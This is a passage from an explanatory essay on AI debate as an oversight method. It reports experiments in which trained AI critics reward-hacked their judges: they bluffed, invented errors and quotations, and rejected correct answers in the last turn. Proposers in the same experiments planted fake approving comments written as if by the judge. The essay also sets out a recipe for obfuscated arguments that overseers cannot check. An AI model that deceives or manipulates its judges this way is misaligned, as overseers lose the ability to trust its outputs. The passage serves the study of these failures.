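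Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020), in *Merchants of doubt*, model a similar tactic in politics. A campaign group tells a policymaker that a problem is serious, and a company that opposes regulation raises doubts about whether the group is biased. The policymaker is rational, but making any policy has a fixed cost, so the policymaker does nothing without a good enough reason to act. This cost lets the company benefit from doubt, but only when it falls within a certain range. If the cost were very low, the policymaker might act despite some doubts about the group. If it were very high, even a trusted group might not persuade the policymaker to act, and the company would have no need to discredit it.

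A critic's opportunities have similar limits. If the judge in the payment debate were only 0.75 confident after hearing the proposer, the critic would win without raising any doubt. If the judge were 0.99 confident, the critic would need a ratio of about 25 to win.

*Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) presents an economic model of how much an industry should spend to persuade citizens that its pollution is harmless. The industry pays for reassuring reports, which citizens mistake for independent science. As scientists become more convinced of the harm, the industry at first spends more and more to keep the public reassured. Once the scientists are certain enough, the reports needed would cost more than they are worth to the industry, and it abruptly stops paying for them.

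The same would apply to a critic that lost 0.05 in reward for each mild doubt of 4 to 3 it raised. Against a judge who was 0.90 confident, it would need three doubts and lose 0.15. At 0.99 it would need twelve and lose 0.60, which is still less than it would gain from a certain win. At 0.999 it would need twenty and lose as much as it gained from winning. If real critics followed this pattern, they would try hardest to cast doubt on answers with strong but not overwhelming support.

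These calculations assume a single verdict. Under Kenton and colleagues' eight-vote scoring, a doubt that changed one vote earned the critic a reward of 0.125. Some quibbles by critics in that study, such as whether a maths problem meant real or complex numbers, occasionally earned a fraction of the reward but rarely won a majority. Averaging the votes gives a smoother training signal, but it also rewards doubts too weak to change the outcome.

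### Why should the judge be moved at all?

The worked example assumes the judge is right to count the doubt as 3 to 1 against. But suppose that whenever a change uses a lock, the critic says the lock might expire early, whether or not the change is safe. The critic is then equally likely to raise the doubt either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge's credence should stay at 0.90. A critic rewarded for every rejection has a reason to attack every answer. A judge who understands this should expect the attack and give it no weight, in which case *m* is 0 and muddying never benefits the critic.

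I find no fault in the arithmetic.

But it requires the judge to know how often the critic raises the doubt against safe changes, and the judge can't learn that from one debate. Training also changes that rate. Suppose an untrained critic raises the worry about the lock against 90% of unsafe changes and 30% of safe ones, so the correct ratio is 3. If training teaches the critic to raise the worry every time, the correct ratio falls to 1, but a judge who learned the ratio from earlier debates will keep using 3.

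Something like this could have happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, where the judge never changed during training. Critics often conceded early on that an answer was correct, but by the end they rarely did. Unless the content of the attacks improved, an attack late in training was therefore weaker evidence of an error than an early one.

A judge who does know the frequencies may still be unable to tell sincere critics from insincere ones. Suppose that half of all critics are sincere and raise the worry in 90% of unsafe cases and 30% of safe ones, while the other half raise it every time. If their words look the same, the judge has to average the two groups' rates. The worry then comes up in 95% of unsafe cases and 65% of safe ones, a ratio of about 1.5. That leaves the credence at 0.86, so the company releases the change.

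This is the best the judge can do, but it means ignoring the sincere critics too. When one of them raises the worry, the change is unsafe about 24% of the time, so the company should hold it under its rule. A judge who believes manufactured doubt will hold too many safe changes. But the doubt can do harm even when it fools nobody, because a judge who discounts it will release some unsafe changes that a sincere critic had warned about.

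The judge can avoid this choice by checking what the critic says. If the critic claims that a particular line releases the lock before the payment is recorded, the judge can read the line, and it no longer matters how often critics make such claims. Elasky and colleagues found that AI judges differ greatly in whether they do this. They reviewed transcripts of debates in which the judge had reached the correct verdict. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, the judge had worked through the problem for itself in at least 91% of these transcripts. In the other two pairings, the judges checked less when a critic took part. For one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. These judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

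Trusting the critic was less dangerous in that study than it would be under constant-sum reward, because when critics were free to agree, their mistakes were mostly endorsements of wrong answers rather than invented objections.

### Persuading a judge who knows the game

A selective critic can disadvantage even a judge who knows exactly how often the critic raises false alarms. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Both the prosecutor and the judge know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

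An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions among 100 defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and so puts the chance that an incriminated defendant is guilty at exactly one half, which is enough for the judge to convict all 60. The prosecutor loses nothing when the investigation clears the other 40, because the judge would have acquitted them anyway.

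The same method would work for a critic that could choose how to test the payment company's software. Suppose that after the proposer has spoken, the judge is 90% confident that each of 310 changes is safe, and that 280 are safe and 30 are unsafe. The critic picks a stress test that all 30 unsafe changes and 119 of the safe ones fail. Each change that fails is then slightly less than 80% likely to be safe, so the company's rule requires it to hold all 149, nearly half the total. If the company held changes only when the judge was at least 80% confident that they were unsafe, no more than seven safe changes could fail along with the 30 unsafe ones for the company to hold them all, so it would hold at most 37.

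Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader can't gain more from a rational judge through any other form of communication. In this example, a critic facing such a judge could never get the company to hold more than about 48% of changes. But if the judge always read the doubt as 3 to 1 against, a critic that raised it every time would get all 310 changes held.

The result requires the critic to commit to a test and report its outcome honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and a tobacco company that publicly commissions an outside study may find it hard to suppress the results. An AI critic that only writes arguments is under no such obligation. It would earn more by also raising the alarm on each of the 161 safe changes it was supposed to leave alone. A rational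 judge would expect this and stop listening, which would leave the critic worse off than if it could bind itself. But a judge that stays fixed throughout training does not keep track of how the critic behaves, so it lacks this protection.

The prosecutor also has no opponent, whereas an AI critic does. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask when competition between interested parties leads them to reveal everything a decision maker needs to know. In their model, the decision maker can verify the information the parties provide. One party may be enough if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and the parties' interests. Suppose the judge knows that the proposer ran ten tests and wants the change released. If the proposer reports only nine results, the judge can assume that the tenth was bad, so the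 proposer might as well report any result that was not bad.

A less sophisticated or less informed decision maker can't rely on this reasoning, and Milgrom and Roberts find that competition does not generally make up for the missing sophistication or information. The exception most relevant to AI debate is that competition can reduce or even remove the need for both when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Debaters under constant-sum reward have completely opposed interests, so this exception counts in favour of debate with weak judges.

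However, both debaters may be unable to confirm or rule out that "the lock might expire early", so it isn't verifiable information in this sense. Their opposed interests don't help if neither of them has the decisive fact, and neither does the judge's scepticism. The judge is right to penalise the proposer for testing the software under heavy traffic and leaving out the result, but if nobody ran the test, the same reasoning lets the critic win because the proposer didn't present evidence it never had.

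## Doubts that an honest opponent cannot answer

The doubt about the lock is hard to dispel because neither debater has the deciding fact. Other doubts are hard to dispel for other reasons. For example, an honest proposer could answer some of them in 600 words but not in 150. Doubts like these are easiest to sort by what would answer them.

| Doubt | What the critic says about the payment software | What would answer it |
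|---|---|---|
| False objection | "Line 40 releases the lock too soon" | Reading line 40 |
| Demand for further proof | "You haven't tested it with twice the traffic" | Running the test, until the next demand |
| Ambiguity | "Payments can go missing" | Settling what "go missing" means |
| Real uncertainty | "Next month's traffic may be unlike anything so far" | Waiting |
| Claim that some step is wrong | "One of your hundreds of steps must be mistaken" | Checking every step, or showing that a mistake would have come to light |

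With enough time, an honest proposer can always answer a false objection, because someone can check it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this should work in a code review. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library function, saying that the library doesn't behave as the proposer claims. The proposer cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge may understand very little of the code, but now only has to look up a version number.

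A limit on words or time can still make a false objection unanswerable, because refuting an objection often takes longer than raising it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show that this can happen even if nobody lies. In their mathematical model, the judge hears only a fixed number of statements. A debater can reveal a true fact that seems to defeat the other side's case, and the opponent must then use one or more statements to reveal the facts that answer it. If this happens enough times, the debate reaches the limit and the judge decides on a surface impression that may be wrong.

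Demands for further proof can go on forever. If the proposer tests the payment software at twice the expected traffic, the critic can ask for a test at three times. The proposer could meet any one demand but never the whole series, so this doubt is unanswerable in principle unless the rules define how much proof is enough. Even a short series favours the critic. Kovařík and Carey consider a claim that is true only if all its parts are true. Suppose it has ten parts and the judge initially gives each a 50% chance of being true. After the proposer proves nine of them, the judge gives the whole claim just a 50% chance, and the critic has only had to avoid proving the tenth.

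The critic who says that payments can "go missing" is exploiting an ambiguity. If the proposer shows that the software eventually records every payment, the critic says it meant that a payment may be absent from the customer's balance for a few seconds. If the proposer says that a few seconds do no harm, the critic replies that losing a customer's money is obviously harmful. The proposer can in principle answer this by getting the critic to say which meaning it intends, but that takes up space in the debate.

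*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI in 2019, in experiments where people stood in for the AI debaters. One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and its displacement would increase, so the water would spill over. This debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when the opponent disputed the increase, and the ice and the air together when the opponent disputed the spill. Each debater had 250 characters for an argument, and pointing out the switch in that space did not work reliably. Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination, covered in a later section, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent.

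Nobody can know how next month's traffic will behave, so an honest proposer should agree with the critic on this and give a probability. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could be required to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. A proposer who gives traffic a 98% chance of staying within the tested range doesn't need to answer a critic who says only that it might not.

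But the reward has to suit answers given as probabilities. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano note that if one debater correctly gives an event a 98% chance and a rival says 99.99%, the rival looks better 98% of the time. They therefore scored each debater by the probability it had given to the right answer. On a logarithmic score, saying 99.99% instead of 98% gains 0.02 when the event happens and loses 5.3 when it doesn't, so exaggerating lowers the average score.

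A judge can't tell real doubts from false ones by their wording alone. "The lock might expire early" is a false objection if the code holds the lock for 30 seconds and no payment can take more than two. The same words express a real uncertainty if the expiry depends on how an outside supplier's clocks behave under load and nobody has measured that.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

The claim that some step in an argument must be wrong has caused the most trouble for the theory of debate. An honest proposer could in principle answer it by having the judge check every step. This is feasible for a short argument, but some arguments have more steps than anyone could check.

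Barnes and colleagues came across the problem in debates about questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood the physics better than the judges, who did not understand it. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates failed because the dishonest debater kept changing the subject. The researchers then had the debaters back their positions with two to four sub-claims in each round. The next round dealt with only one disputed point, and this continued until the dispute was small enough for the judge to settle.

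Beth Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so should squirt water further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

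Barnes and Christiano used the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument with only a few wrong steps, where both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which steps are wrong. By the end of 2020, they thought they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. Quick tests can show that such a number is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose the debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that there are no such factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which one, they could factor the number.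 The honest debater can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

The dishonest debater can also make false claims a smaller share of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, divides the possible factors into many intervals, and the debater claims that each one contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, however many intervals there are.

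In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano used a general recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, true or not.
2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help your case if the judge accepted it.
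4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend both of those statements in the same way.

Suppose the payment change is unsafe and the proposer has to defend it. The proposer might choose the sub-claim "the software never handles two payments to the same account at once". If that is true, the error must lie in the step from there to "the change is safe", perhaps because payments can also fail in some other way. If it is false, the proposer has a false claim that supports its case and that the opponent doesn't know is false. After many repetitions, the proposer either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

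### Exactly one false claim

Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic that shows how the error spreads. A debater argues for a false claim *F* by claiming both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*", where *A* is a statement with an even chance of being true. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *F* is false, "*A* implies *F*" is false if *A* is true, and true if *A* is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, but a debater who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which.

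Each claim then gets the same treatment. To defend a statement *S*, pick another even-chance statement *B* and claim both "*B* implies *S*" and "(*B* implies *S*) implies *S*". If *S* is true, both claims are true. If *S* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one it is depends on *B*. Using *B* to defend "*A*" and *C* to defend "*A* implies *F*" gives four claims, each with a one in four chance of being the false one:

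| If | The only false claim is |
|---|---|
| *A* is false and *B* is true | *B* implies *A* |
| *A* is false and *B* is false | (*B* implies *A*) implies *A* |
| *A* is true and *C* is true | *C* implies (*A* implies *F*) |
| *A* is true and *C* is false | (*C* implies (*A* implies *F*)) implies (*A* implies *F*) |

Each further level doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is false. After ten levels the tree has 1,024 final claims, or leaves. A debater who knew whether *A*, *B*, *C* and the rest were true could find the false leaf directly, so the trick works only with statements that the opponent can't decide.

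It is less certain that ordinary arguments behave like this. Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021) that her team had not robustly shown that debaters could produce such arguments. The team had written a number of them, looked them over and concluded that somebody with practice could do so in general. The researchers also said, in reply to a reader's comment on their report, that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The physics examples are therefore weaker evidence than the logic, which proves that such arguments exist but gives little indication of how often a debater could build one about payment software.

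### Checking 20 leaves out of 1,024

Suppose the proposer defends the payment change with an argument of 1,024 leaves, all of which must be true. At a minute each, a judge would need about 17 hours to check them all, so the judge checks 20 at random. If exactly one leaf is false, the chance of finding it is 20/1,024, or about 2%. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees 20 true statements, just as they would if the whole argument were sound.

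A clean check is therefore 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is flawed. A judge who began with 50% confidence that the argument is sound should move to 50.5%. To reach the 80% that the payment company requires before a release, the judge would have to check 768 leaves and find nothing wrong.

Choosing the leaves more cleverly doesn't solve the problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a limit for a checker who can pick each leaf based on the previous ones, question the proposer freely and get help from an honest critic. For any way of using 20 checks on an argument like this, there is a flawed version that the checker accepts almost as often as the sound one, with the two acceptance rates differing by at most 20/1,024. The proof assumes that the checker can learn whether a leaf is true only by having it judged.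 A critic who understood the subject well enough to see where the flaw was likely to be could do better, but in an obfuscated argument, neither debater has that understanding.

The limit comes more from the argument's fragility than from its length. Li and colleagues compare the argument with a claim that is true only if most of the published papers in a field support it. If the proposer says that two thirds do but at most half do, it must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those it listed as supporting the claim. Checking one listed paper at random then has at least a 25% chance of exposing an error, and checking 20 has a more than 99% chance. But if the proposer says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the result, and the critic has to check all 50.

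Real judges also make mistakes. In the physics debates, the two sides often disagreed only slightly about a leaf. In the published honest arguments, the largest gap was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano, who published the arguments, thought was probably unreasonable to expect. If the payment judge wrongly rejects one true leaf in every 100, twenty checks will find at least one apparent flaw in about 18% of sound arguments and 20% of flawed ones. Checking all 1,024 leaves would find about ten apparent flaws in a sound argument and about eleven in a flawed one.

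A judge may also trust a debater too much after confirming some of their claims. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports a small experiment in which AI models debated questions about invented countries and the judge could look up facts. With no look-ups, the dishonest debater persuaded the stronger of two AI judges in 1.9% of cases. This rose to 9.4% with two look-ups and fell to zero with twenty, though the last figure comes from only 39 debates. For the weaker judge, two look-ups raised the rate from 18.6% to 26.1%. In about 80% of the weaker judge's new mistakes, it had confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and taken that as a reason to believe the rest. Many of the stronger judge's new mistakes came from misleading answers by the model that looked up the facts, which is more a fault of the experiment than of the judge. No debater used an obfuscated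 argument, but a judge that trusts a debater after confirming irrelevant statements would do badly against one, since nearly every leaf it checked would be true.

### The default decides

The judge of the payment debate knows that the argument has either one flaw or none, and after 20 clean checks is 50.5% confident that it has none. The proposer says a flaw is unlikely, and the critic says there must be one somewhere. Each would say this whether or not the argument was sound, so the default verdict settles the debate.

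| Argument with 1,024 leaves, 20 checked | Accept unless a flaw is shown | Reject unless every leaf is shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Proposer wins 100% | Critic wins 100% |
| One false leaf | Proposer wins 98% | Critic wins 100% |

Barnes and colleagues' 2019 rules treated an argument as correct if the opposing debater could not exhibit a flaw in it. The researchers noticed that a dishonest debater could exploit this with a very large, slightly flawed argument. Their debates also followed a single path through the argument tree, which makes the problem worse. An opponent who has to guess which half contains the flaw at each of ten levels has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf. Training under this rule would reward a proposer for answers backed by long, fragile arguments, as long as no single step looked wrong.

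The rule on the right protects the payment company from such arguments, but it lets the critic defeat any sound argument that is too long to check. Without reading the code, the critic can object that "with this many steps, one of them must be wrong." The objection works equally well against a safe change and an unsafe one, and the critic can use it again on the next proposer. An honest proposer could respond only by offering answers that have short or robust arguments, and Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation in a protocol covered later, which rejects fragile arguments because it can't distinguish true ones from false ones.

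In a debate between rival answers, each debater may have an argument that the other can't fault. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that she worried about such draws as much as about the dishonest debater winning, because a method that kept producing draws would be unusable.

### "If there were a flaw, you would have found it"

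An honest proposer can reply that a capable critic would have found any flaw in the argument, so the critic's failure to name one is evidence that there isn't one. People reason this way when they trust a mathematical proof that many experts have read.

A critic's failure to name a flaw is strong evidence that an argument is sound only if the critic usually finds the flaws that exist. Suppose it finds 95% of them and never names one that isn't there. Its failure to name a flaw is then 20 times as likely if the argument is sound, which raises a judge's confidence in the argument from 50% to about 95%. If the critic finds only 2% of flaws, the same failure raises that confidence to just 50.5%. The two sides then have to debate the critic's success rate, which is no easier to agree on. A critic that benefits from rejection will say the rate is low, and every proposer, including one with an obfuscated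 argument, will say it is high.

In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater could probably win this dispute, because the proof that a primality test works is fairly short and finding an error in it is much easier than factoring a huge number. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect that example to defeat debate. In the physics debates, they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments. Both were long, and an error at any one of many points could invalidate either. One honest argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out.

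Barnes and Christiano list several ways the reply can fail. It may be false because the critic would have missed the flaw, it may be true without the honest debater knowing it, or the honest debater may know it for a reason it can't convey to the judge. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may correctly sense that an argument is needlessly messy but be unable to prove it to someone who has solved none. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might notice that something looked fishy, since arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. An AI system's confidence may likewise rest on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. To justify it step by step, the system would need a record of how well the rule had done on each example, which it probably doesn't have.

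One reader of their report suggested a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but expected the same difficulty, because the honest side would still have to justify its feel for the subject. Kovařík and Carey had already warned that a debate about whether someone is arguing fairly may be harder to judge than the original question.

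*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests replacing this dispute with a test. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two primes it chose and shows the product to a copy of the proposer that has not seen the debate. If the copy is just as sure that each interval contains no factor, the critic can reveal the primes and show that the proposer's assurances are worthless. For the payment software, a critic could hide timing errors in similar code and see whether the proposer clears that code too.

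The test requires planted problems that the proposer can't distinguish from real ones, and these are hard to make in some fields. The post's example is puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data unpredictably. Producing even one such puzzle with a known solution can be computationally hard. A commenter also objected that the fresh copy can simply answer "I don't know". To count this against the proposer, the judge would need a reason to think the planted problem was about as hard as the real one. A co-author of the post replied that they did not know how to make that assumption precise in a useful way.

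## What AI critics learned when rejection paid them

Trained critics have mostly raised doubts that were simpler than obfuscated arguments. The best evidence comes from two experiments published in the summer of 2026, in which researchers trained AI systems to debate mathematics problems. Each debater's reward depended on the judge's verdict, not the true answer. But the researchers knew the answers, so they could see when a critic had talked the judge out of a correct solution.

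### Correct solutions that critics called incomplete

The smaller of the two experiments, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, used the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker, or the same Qwen model as the debaters. In the two-turn format, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The four-turn format added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic before the judge decided.

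The critics learned to attack solutions whether they were right or wrong. They told the judge, in harsh, emotional language, that a solution was not a complete proof. In the four-turn format, the critic would even agree at first that the solution seemed correct, then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps in this format, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The same happened to the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

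A critic can easily learn to object that a solution is incomplete, because the objection is almost always partly true. Any solution short enough to read leaves out some steps, so the critic can always demand further proof.

The proposers still became more accurate. With the weaker judge, they did better than a proposer trained without a critic, but worse than one trained on the true answers. This is possible because, as Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects nine out of ten correct solutions, but a correct solution still receives five times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions. If the payment company used the same judge to decide what to release, though, it would hold 90% of its safe changes.

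The researchers blamed the critic's reward, which gave no credit for honesty, and the critic's having the last word. Their experiment can't separate the two causes because the critic spoke last in both formats. They also reported only one random seed. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the questions, and they think this led the researchers to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that sees few wrong solutions also has little to gain from learning to find real errors.

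### Better answers from a critic that quibbled

Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The critic spoke once, after the proposer, under a word limit.

On problems held back from training, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A proposer trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that the peak was higher with the critic, but describes this figure as overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The 77.3% comes from a single run.

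The difference between training with and without a critic matters more after accuracy peaks. Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or the critic, that approved of its reasoning. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

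The critic therefore helped even though it was rewarded for every rejection. Late in training, it relied on two kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, and it quibbled over the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. Neither debater seemed to improve much after the first 40% of training, so the quibbling was probably not temporary.

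Two of the published debates illustrate a good objection and a bad one. In the first, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression involving three positive numbers. It calculated the value at a point that no three positive numbers can reach and got about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the point was unattainable. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

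In the second, the proposer correctly found that log₂*x*, 1 + log₄*x* and log₈4*x* form a geometric sequence when *x* is 64 or 1/4. It reduced the problem to a quadratic equation, which can have at most two solutions, and checked both. The critic declared the solution wrong, alleging that the proposer had contradicted itself in handling *x* = 1 and hadn't ruled out other answers. The judge rejected this objection of about 80 words, but needed more than 1,000 words to do it.

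The critic missed a better quibble. When *x* is 1/4, the sequence is −2, 0, 0, and some textbooks define a geometric sequence as having no zeros. Algebra could not have answered that objection, because it depends on which definition was intended.

The game's rules made objections like these more effective than they should have been. The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct. But once it accepted that a step was doubtful, it could no longer trust the answer and might have to solve the problem itself, which Kenton and colleagues note is much harder than spotting an error. A critic could therefore make the judge doubt a correct answer by raising a true but irrelevant complaint about a skipped step.

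### Telling the critic to be honest

The critic's standard instructions in these experiments called it an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was "to the truth, not to winning at any cost". It was supposed to confirm correct solutions and, in incorrect ones, name only the error that changed the answer. Training still taught it to stop conceding, because confirming a correct solution gave the reward to the proposer.

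Kenton and colleagues also tried instructions that matched the reward, telling the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic found no error, it was supposed to tell the judge which part of the solution deserved the most attention, and not suggest that the solution was correct, because "isolating the mistake is difficult, and you may have missed it". Critics trained with either set of instructions ended up behaving the same way.

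There is a reasonable case for the second set of instructions, since a critic that finds no flaw may have missed one, and a judge with limited time benefits from knowing where to look. But the instructions also let a critic cast doubt on a solution without making a claim that could prove false.

In one published example, the proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations, *y* = ¾*x* and *x*^*y* = *y*^*x*. The critic asked the judge to examine the derivative of (ln *t*)/*t* carefully and called the step crucial, but did not say that anything was wrong with it. The derivative was correct, and the answer did not depend on it because the proposer had found *x* separately with ordinary algebra. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge ruled in the proposer's favour.

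The critic was instructed to name any error it found. A judge who knew this could have inferred that a critic that only points at a step, as this one did, has probably found nothing, but the judge's instructions did not mention it. If judges did start to discount vague warnings, training would encourage critics to make definite accusations instead.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the debaters to mislead. The proposer began by giving wrong answers on purpose, but training led it to solve the problems properly. The critic, when facing a weaker judge, was still inventing arithmetic errors at the end of training. They differed because a proposer that follows the instructions has to defend a wrong answer against an opponent rewarded for exposing it, whereas a critic that invents an error in a correct answer gets the full reward whenever the judge believes it.

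### When the judge can't check

The judge in that last test was the same model with its private reasoning switched off and its replies limited to 50 words. Kenton and colleagues weakened it so that it could not solve the problems itself and would have to rely on the debate.

Critics facing this judge mostly bluffed. They made up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and they used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Almost all their valid objections were about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, and its verdicts were much less reliable than the standard judge's.

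When the proposer could reply, the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics, and the proposer's accuracy rose nearly to its level with the standard judge and no reply. In its replies, though, the proposer also used bold type and capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. A reply made no difference with the standard judge, because that judge already caught most bluffs without one.

This fits the complaint about the critic having the last word in the MATH experiment but doesn't prove it, because a reply both takes the last word from the critic and gives the judge more information. The critic also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment, and that didn't ruin the judge's performance.

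### Choosing the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment studied the effect of a stronger critic without training one. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, and had a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judge each pair. It could then calculate what would happen if each debater always used whichever of several attempts most improved its chance of winning. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs that Sonnet usually got wrong.

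Adding a critic generally led to more accurate solutions. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no further difference. One reason may be that the critic was told not to concede or even hedge, so an ordinary critique was already an all-out attack. Choosing among 20 solutions is also a much weaker form of optimisation than training. In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the proposer were no better than no critic. A proposer may learn to beat an unchanging critic over a long training run, and Arcadia's method would not reveal this.

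The overall result does not reflect large differences between questions. On half of the programming problems, the most damaging critiques led to better solutions. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to the critiques' ability to identify a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong answer. But the example it gives shows that the judge checked very little.

In this example, the program used an incorrect formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network with *N* arms of length *M*. In one critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length one, for which it gives 6. The critic calculated that the true value was also 6, so it could say only that the formula must fail somewhere else. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In another critique, the critic tested the same case, calculated a true value of 4 and declared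 the formula refuted. After that critique, the judge's estimate was zero.

The true value is 5. The first step always reaches the end of one arm. From there, each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. Both critiques had therefore found a case where the formula fails, but got the sum wrong. The judge had to answer in a single word with no reasoning, and believed the critique that claimed to have a refutation.

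On another programming problem, the program was flawed, but no critique produced an input that made it fail. The strongest critique correctly explained that the program's search method could miss the cheapest option, but then worked through examples in which the method succeeded and added that a more complicated case might go wrong. Selecting for damaging critiques reduced accuracy on this problem. An honest critic had a doubt it could not prove, and a critic that had found no flaw could have written something very similar about a correct program.

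False objections did count against the critic in these debates. Sonnet had no private space to reason, so it often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then, the judge was suspicious and might dismiss the real flaw too. So a critic can lose credibility within a single debate, even when the judge has no memory of earlier ones, but only if the judge notices that the first objections were false.

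A follow-up comment under Arcadia Alignment's post reports that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy far more than picking the most damaging one, except on the programming problems when the proposer could reply. Averaging also reduces the effect of any single bluff that happens to fool the judge.

### Judges who repeat what the critic says

Elasky and colleagues let critics agree with the proposer and did not train them, so their study shows what critics do when they aren't rewarded for rejection. In the three model pairings where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the MATH experiment, where critics were trained to win rejections, the rejection of correct answers rose. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast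 is what one would expect if the reward caused the spurious critiques.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge then has something to gain from listening, but it also has to notice when the critic is mistaken. On this, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give discouraging figures for three pairings. They show the judge's recall, which is roughly the share of answers it classified correctly:

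| Debaters | Judge | When the critic was right | When the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
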